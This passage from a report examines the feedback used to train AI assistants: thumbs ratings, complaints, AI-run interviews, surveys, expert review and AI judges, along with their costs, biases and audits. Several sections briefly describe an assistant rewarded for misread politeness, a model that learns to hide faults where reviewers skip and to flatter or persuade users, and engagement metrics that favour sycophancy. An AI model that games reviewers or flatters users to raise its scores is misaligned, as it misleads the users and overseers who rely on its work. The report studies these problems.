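Human checkers agreed closely with the AI's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed a planted error, with a score of 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For real chats the score was only 0.24, so the figures of 89% and 53% are much less certain, which weakens the reply. The study also trained no models, so it did not test its prediction that the benefit would carry over to training. Kleine Buening and colleagues' small gains on checkable tests are consistent with that prediction. A direct test would train one model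 on complaints that apply to everyone and another on the same requests without the complaints, then score both on tasks with verifiable answers.

### Polite failures

Both studies focused on complaints, but many dissatisfied people don't complain. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) showed how much damage misread politeness can do. A very small model completed 30 shopping tasks a day for a simulated user. A separate model judged from the user's reactions which attempts had gone well, and each night the shopping model trained on those attempts.

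In one case, the shopper wanted men's loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the reader gave this the top score. Three of five runs learned from between one and three such failures on the first night, dropped to between 0 and 3 points out of 100, and never recovered. Runs that learned from the true outcomes reached about 62 points.

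Kongsilp then built a reader that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier reader. Four of five runs now scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, for reasons that remain unclear. Clear verdicts were rare, so the model had learned from only about two attempts a day.

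A larger reader might not solve the problem. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled examples for the reader wrongly labelled about half of the sarcastic reactions, and half of the politely unhappy ones, as approval, even though it had written them itself on request.

Sincere thanks can also mislead. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking. The reader understood their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it approved had failed. Written thanks are no better than a thumbs rating at revealing the same hidden booking error. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the improved reader after seeing the earlier one fail, so the exact rates won't carry over to real products.

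One remedy is to train mainly on whether the agent completed the task and use the user's words to help judge individual steps. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) did this with customer-service agents, treating the customer's next message as rough evidence about the step just before it. Average results improved for models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Most of the gain came from telecom support, where customers' reactions were informative, but results got worse in some other areas.

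### Interviews by the tens of thousands

Corrections rarely show how an assistant has affected someone's life. Interviews can, but a researcher can conduct only a few a day. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a version of Claude that conducts interviews. Researchers set the goals and revise the questions that Claude drafts. Claude then talks with each participant for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. AI tools sort the transcripts by theme, and researchers interpret the results.

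Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports the responses of 80,508 Claude users who accepted an invitation to take part during one week of December 2025. It followed a trial with 1,250 professionals. Asked how AI could develop against their values, 27% of the users raised unreliability, 22% a loss of human autonomy, 16% a decline in their own thinking and 11% harm to wellbeing or dependence on AI. Developers also face conflicting complaints, since 11% worried that AI was too agreeable and 12% that it was too restricted.

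The interviews also showed that people who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it. A thumbs-up on a comforting answer would record that the user valued the comfort, but not any fear of dependence.

Some participants described regrets that a rating of a single answer could not capture. A South Korean user who confided in Claude while a friendship was under strain lost the friend and said, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." An American said that Claude had reinforced a mistaken view of family problems and should have been more critical. A student in Japan said that Claude seemed to be drawing the line between them, and that even this remark didn't feel like the student's own opinion. These accounts identify specific failures, but they don't establish how common the failures are or whether Claude caused them.

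### What interviews distort

People don't always describe their own behaviour accurately. In the trial with professionals, 65% said that AI mainly worked alongside them and 35% that it did tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, the split was 47% to 49%. The gap may arise because the samples differed or because people rework answers after the chat ends, but participants may also have misremembered or wanted to appear in charge. All 125 creative professionals wanted to keep control of their work, but many then described AI making the creative decisions, which one musician hated to admit.

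The interviewer may strengthen this wish to make a good impression. Participants knew they were talking to an AI about AI, and Claude's users were talking to the product they were discussing. Almost 98% of the professionals rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7, but satisfaction at the time of rating doesn't show that the interview drew out the truth. The larger study also recruited only active users and asked about hopes before fears, which Anthropic acknowledges may have made the answers more positive.

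The AI that sorts the transcripts is another source of error. Claude counted 27% of people as concerned about unreliability when it classified their answers to the question about worries, and 37% when it looked for the theme anywhere in the interview. Both figures are correct, but reporting only one makes the result look more precise than it is. If Claude tends to overlook certain complaints about Claude, interviewing more people won't correct that.

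Anthropic called its study of 80,000 conversations the largest qualitative study ever conducted. Social Science Space's *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* (2026) responds that "qualitative" describes a study's purpose as well as its type of data. Sorting the conversations into percentages produces something close to a survey with long answers. This is useful, but it differs from understanding a few lives in depth.

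Anthropic released the transcripts of the interviews with the 1,250 professionals, so outside researchers can check the AI's reading of them. But the details that make an interview informative also make it hard to anonymise. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary AI models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, in some cases identifying the person.

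Following the same people over time reduces the reliance on memory. For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published in December, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and followed up with 624 of them six months later. Wellbeing was more closely linked to how deliberately people used AI than to how much they used it. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the findings, reports that 80% of those interviewed about their skills said they had improved a skill or learned a new one. Yet the follow-up group's average self-rated competence fell slightly, from 4.21 to 4.12, and it fell three times as much among people aged 18 to 24. Stories and ratings from the same study can therefore suggest different conclusions. The fall may have nothing to do with AI, but a developer who read only the success stories would not have known to investigate it.

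### Reward or guide

A developer could have an AI score each interview for how much the assistant had helped and train the assistant to raise that score. This would bring back the credit-assignment problem, since one interview may cover hundreds of conversations. It would also reward the assistant for whatever makes people speak well of it, such as persuading them that they are learning, whether or not they are. And if Claude conducts the interview, codes it and trains on the result, none of these steps will catch the errors that Claude can't see.

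Anthropic states in its privacy notice for the December 2025 sessions that it will use the interview responses for research and to improve its models. Its *Societal Impacts* page lists changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements as results of such research, so the interviews seem to serve more as guidance for developers than as a reward.

Guidance is also the safer use. A developer can't learn from the South Korean user's story which of Claude's answers to make less likely. But the story can prompt the developer to write test conversations in which someone confides in the assistant instead of a friend, decide with outside experts what a good answer would do, and train the model on that basis. Later interviews can help check whether the change worked, provided nobody has trained the model to do well in them.

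## What better feedback costs and where it stops

To find out whether Ana came to regret the assistant's advice, a company has to reach her weeks or months later, persuade her to answer and perhaps pay her. Her thumbs-up arrived within minutes and cost the company nothing. The table compares six kinds of feedback, with prices and volumes from 2025 and 2026. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Signal | Price per judgement | Volume | Delay | Information | Ease of gaming |
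|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and hearts | No payment to the rater | 0.1% to 0.6% of answers | Minutes | Liked or disliked | Easy: anyone can volunteer a rating |
| Paid comparisons | \$1 to over \$10 | 233,319 in one dataset | Weeks | Which of two answers is better | Moderate: careless work is the main risk |
| Expert review | \$55 to \$86 | 1,980 per model in one test | Hours | A verdict on specialised work | Hard, unless the reviewer misses a hidden fault |
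| Delayed surveys | \$10 after a year | 439 replies from 1,182 people | Weeks to a year | The user's later view | Harder: the company picks whom to ask |
| Interviews | | 80,508 in a week | Up to months after the events | Reasons and circumstances | Moderate: people may want to look good |
| AI feedback | Under \$0.01 | Limited mainly by budget | Seconds to minutes | Whatever the instructions ask for | Easy for a model that trains against the judge |

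The empty cell is the price of an interview, which Anthropic has not published.

### What the prices include

In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about \$1 or more, sometimes over \$10, per prompt. A judgement from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Companies usually buy human comparisons in bulk. According to Lambert, a smaller contract costs about \$500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. At these prices, that buys roughly 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. Buyers often have to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. Demand is still strong. ddkang's blog post *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* quotes Bloomberg figures showing that Scale AI, a large seller of such data, took in about \$870 million in 2024 and expected \$2 billion in 2025.

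Simple labels cost much less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at 8.3 cents each, about 80 times the price of a label from GPT-5.2. But the advertised price can leave out the cost of discarded work. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people and AI models whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers cost \$40.98 per 100 examples, or \$93.33 per 100 usable examples after the researchers excluded unreliable workers.

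Expert feedback costs far more. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) puts one expert review of a research proposal at \$54.90. *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI test built on tasks from 44 occupations, puts the average review of an AI's work at \$86. Both figures are estimates based on typical wages, and OpenAI's researchers say theirs is probably too low because they recruited highly experienced people. For its own models, OpenAI collected nine expert judgements on each of 220 tasks. At \$86 per judgement, testing one model would cost about \$170,000.

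Once annotators have read the answers carefully, giving more detailed feedback can take little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two answers, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. An AI model rewrote each disliked passage, so each comparison produced about ten training pairs instead of one.

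### How many people a company has to ask

Suppose 80% of users say a month later that an assistant served them well, and a company wants to know whether a new version raises that to 81%. It assigns users at random to the old or new version and surveys both groups. The number of replies it needs from each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

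where $p_1$ is 0.80 and $p_2$ is 0.81. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The answer is about 24,600 replies per group. If 3% of those asked reply, the company has to ask about 820,000 people in each group, or 1.64 million in all.

At \$10 per reply, the two groups would cost about \$490,000, roughly the price of Lambert's smaller contract for comparisons. Payment would probably raise the reply rate, so the company could ask fewer people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so asking 1.64 million of them would mean asking about one in 500. A product with two million users would have to ask most of them to run a single test.

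Larger differences are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% takes about 900 replies per group, which means asking 30,000 people. But the harms that matter most may be rare. If an assistant seriously misleads one user in 1,000 and a new version halves that rate, the company needs about 47,000 replies per group to detect the improvement, assuming that every victim recognises the harm and reports it.

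### The people who do not answer

More replies reduce random error but don't correct the bias caused by people who don't reply. Suppose satisfaction is 80% under both versions and 3% of users normally reply. If the new version lowers the reply rate of dissatisfied users from 3% to 2.8%, measured satisfaction rises to 81.1%. The company would find the improvement it was looking for even though satisfaction hadn't changed. The overall reply rate would fall only from 3% to 2.96%, which is small enough to be mistaken for chance even with 820,000 people in each group. This is the same selection bias that affects thumbs ratings, even though the survey costs far more.

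People who have stopped using an assistant are especially likely to be missing from feedback data. They never see surveys inside the app, may ignore the company's emails, and gain nothing from improving a product they no longer use. Some of them left because the assistant's advice failed, so their answers would give the company information that its current users can't provide.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later. They paid \$4 for the first survey and \$10 for the second, but only 439 people (37%) completed both. Nearly 60% of the original group had left Prolific, the site used to recruit and pay them, which accounts for about 95% of the people lost. More than nine in ten of those still on the site replied. The main obstacle was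 therefore losing contact with participants, which a larger payment can't fix.

But recruiting through an outside site had the advantage of reaching people who had stopped using Character.AI. They made up 108 of the 439 who returned, about a quarter, and a survey inside the app would have missed them.

The direction in which dropout biases a result is also hard to guess. In this study, heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The best predictor of returning was how many paid tasks someone had already completed on Prolific, so the follow-up overrepresented habitual survey-takers. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for each person's estimated chance of returning, but they acknowledge that this can't remove bias from things they didn't measure. For example, if someone's life got worse after the first survey and they then dropped out, their earlier answers wouldn't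 show the change.

Shorter studies lose fewer people. Ibrahim and colleagues paid about \$12 an hour plus a \$10 bonus, and still lost 15.7% of their chatbot users in three weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) began with 183 people. After three weeks 155 remained, and 133 of them answered another survey four weeks later. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reached 114 of 149 people after a year, but all 149 had been patient enough to finish a five-week study first. The researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so they couldn't check whether the people who dropped out had more of it.

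### Privacy, fatigue and deliberate distortion

To learn how advice turned out, a company has to link an old conversation to something the same person reports or does later. Privacy protections often deliberately prevent this. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts of conversations with Claude, so if a user returned a week later to describe how the advice had gone, they couldn't connect the two chats. At Meta, Nie and colleagues filter out identifying details before conversations reach annotators or training, which protects users but makes it harder to ask them later what happened.

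Asking for consent solves the ethical problem better than the statistical one, since people who agree may differ from people who refuse. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) asked one group to stop using AI for a time. Two weeks after that period ended, 233 of them answered a survey, but only 172 shared the AI usage records needed to check what they said. Outcomes can also involve people who have not consented, such as Ana's brother if she lets a company follow up on the family loan.

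Survey fatigue limits how often a company can ask users for feedback. A company that tested ten updates a year to the precision in the example above would send 16.4 million requests. Some people would stop replying, and others would click anything to close the window. Even willing participants tire, and Anthropic notes that people in its large interview study may have put less effort into later questions. A small random sample with one or two good questions can therefore be more useful than a prompt after every conversation.

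Users can also distort ratings deliberately. Fans of one personality might praise it in bulk, and opponents of a change might mark down every answer. Because ratings are rare, a few people can have a large effect. At Meta's usual rate, a million answers receive about 1,000 hearts, so 100 insincere ones would raise the total by 10%. That is about as large as the increase Meta's experiment got from putting a moderate weight on hearts. An A/B test gives some protection because random assignment splits these users between the two versions, but training data lacks this protection. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial, but they did little filtering, partly to avoid introducing new biases.

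Companies can limit how much each account's ratings count, or look for sudden bursts of similar ratings. Both measures risk discarding sincere feedback, since a real fault can also provoke thousands of complaints in an afternoon. Inviting a random sample of users to rate answers is a stronger defence, because campaigners can't choose to be in the sample.

### Work that raters cannot judge

Paying raters more doesn't help if they can't tell good work from bad. A patient can judge whether an explanation was clear, but usually not whether the diagnosis was right. Hiring a doctor as the rater helps, but even experts disagree. In *GDPval*, two experts gave the same verdict on a piece of work 71% of the time.

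Long tasks make the problem worse. The tasks in *GDPval* would take an expert nearly seven hours on average, and reviewing an AI's version took 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its drafts in about four and a half minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates that if an expert has to review every draft, the work can't go more than 3.7 times as fast, even if the drafts are instant. One expert can review about four drafts in an eight-hour day, while an assistant could produce more than 100.

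*Counting the Bandages* also points out that the *GDPval* calculation assumes perfect review. A reviewer who spends two hours on a day's work has to skip some of it, and training will favour work whose faults lie in the parts that reviewers skip. An ordinary user who delegates a day's work and glances at the result has even less basis for judging it. Programs can check some aspects of the work, such as whether code passes its tests, but not whether a business plan is wise.

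### AI judges as a substitute

AI feedback avoids several of these limits. A judge model doesn't get tired, can read every word of a long report, and costs little enough to grade millions of answers. In the proposal study, experts cost 346 to 823 times as much as the AI for a typical batch of 30 to 70 proposals, even though they scored each proposal only once and the AI compared every pair. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* points out that AI companies have sold their services at a loss, so the real gap may be smaller.

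However, an AI judge doesn't provide independent evidence of benefit. Its developers trained it partly on human ratings, so it may share the raters' tastes, and the wording of its instructions can accidentally reward flattery. Lambert also reports that models tend to prefer their own answers over other models'. Most importantly, the judge has access only to the conversation. It can predict how Ana's brother will react to her message, but it hasn't observed his reaction, and querying it more times doesn't change that.

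OpenAI's automated grader for *GDPval* agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. OpenAI still doesn't consider it a full substitute for expert graders. An agreement rate also doesn't show whether the grader's errors are random or biased in one direction, for instance toward confident answers.

A small sample of good human feedback can measure that lean. Suppose an AI judge rates 100,000 conversations and decides that 85% served the user well. The company then follows up 1,000 of those users, chosen at random, and all of them reply. The judge approved 85% of their conversations too, but only 78% of the users agree that the advice served them well. The corrected estimate is

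$$\text{AI average on all} \;+\; \text{average of (human} - \text{AI) on the sample} = 85\% - 7\% = 78\%$$

The 1,000 users alone would give the same 78%, so the judge only makes the estimate more precise. If the judge disagreed with 110 of them, approving 90 conversations that the users didn't and rejecting 20 that they did approve, the margin of error would be 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.6 without the judge. The company would need about 1,600 user replies to match that without the judge. At \$10 each, the extra 600 would cost \$6,000, while 100,000 AI judgements cost at most \$1,000. The saving is useful but modest, and it would shrink if the judge agreed with users less often.

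The sample has to be random for this to work. Lambert describes systems that send the hardest cases to people and the rest to AI. That improves the labels, but a company can't estimate the AI judge's average error from the hard cases alone, because they leave out the cases where the judge is confident and wrong. The company therefore needs a random sample as well. If the dissatisfied users in that sample don't reply, the correction will be biased in the same way as any other survey.

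Human judgements can also guide the AI judge directly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to train reward models, gave AI judges nearly the same written guidelines as its human annotators. With each new pair of answers, it also showed the judge up to eight examples from a human-checked collection. This lets a small amount of careful human work influence a very large dataset. But if the people who checked the examples favoured flattery, the judge will learn to favour it too. Developers should also keep some human judgements out of the examples so they can test the judge against them.

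### Why companies prefer signals tied to use

A company can have legitimate reasons to prefer thumbs-up/down ratings, return visits and long conversations as feedback. These signals cost little, arrive quickly and come from real users. Nie and colleagues could test each model on about 10% of traffic per group and get an answer in a week, whereas a survey of later outcomes can take months. Use is also reasonable evidence of value, since people tend to abandon tools that don't help them. If a product is meant to entertain, return visits come close to measuring whether it succeeds.

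Use also brings in money, through subscriptions or advertising, so managers need to measure it anyway. Relying on that measure becomes a problem when flattery raises use as well as usefulness does. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic assistant than among users of the neutral one. A company that measured only use would count this weaker preference as a success.

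Zhang and colleagues found that the people who used Character.AI most intensively were the most likely to still be using it a year later. At that point, heavier users spent less time with others in person and reported lower wellbeing. The associations were small, and lonely people may turn to chatbots more, but a company still can't assume that the people who use its product most are the ones it helps most.

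Flattery can also drive users away. Some of the people Anthropic interviewed already worried that AI was too agreeable. Their most common worry was unreliability, which an assistant makes worse when it confirms mistakes. A business that pays for code or legal research loses money when the assistant approves a bad plan. Kirk and colleagues also found that the appeal of a warm manner faded over four weeks. Specialising in engagement can weaken a model's other abilities too. An early version of Meta's character model scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that its developers started from. Users of a general assistant would care about that drop, though fans of a fictional character might not.

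Whether flattery is profitable therefore depends on the product, the customers and the period over which the company measures profit. A subscription business that keeps customers for years has more reason to care what they think later than one that needs to show growth this quarter. Both will find it easier to act on a weekly number than on what customers think later.

### What outsiders could check

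Companies can publish their own findings, but many people won't take their word for it. In survey results that Anthropic published, just 15% of Americans trusted AI companies with decisions about the technology's development and use. An outside auditor with access to company records could check:

- how much weight user ratings had in training, and whether the company tested a version without them;
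- reply and drop-out rates for each version, including among people who had left;
- whether an A/B test favoured a model that did worse on sycophancy tests, and which result decided the launch;
- whether the company's early measures had predicted what users said months later.

None of this requires publishing private conversations, and it could also settle questions that outsiders can't. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common among rated Claude chats between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether this reflected a change in the assistant, in its users, or only in who leaves ratings. Comparing the rated chats with a random sample from the same months would help separate these explanations.

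Disclosure also has limits. Lambert notes that data vendors' contracts often forbid buyers from publishing what they make with the data, and that as of 2026 no open model had come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Publishing the exact test questions would let developers train models to pass them. Auditors also can't examine outcomes that a company never recorded.

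Independent researchers could collect some of that missing evidence. Zhang and colleagues reached former Character.AI users without the company's help, but they couldn't see when it had changed its models, so they couldn't tell whether those changes had affected their results. A company could supply the random assignment and the date of each update, while an outside group recruited the participants, kept their contact details and asked the questions. The company wouldn't need to see individual answers, and people who had stopped using the assistant would still be in the study.
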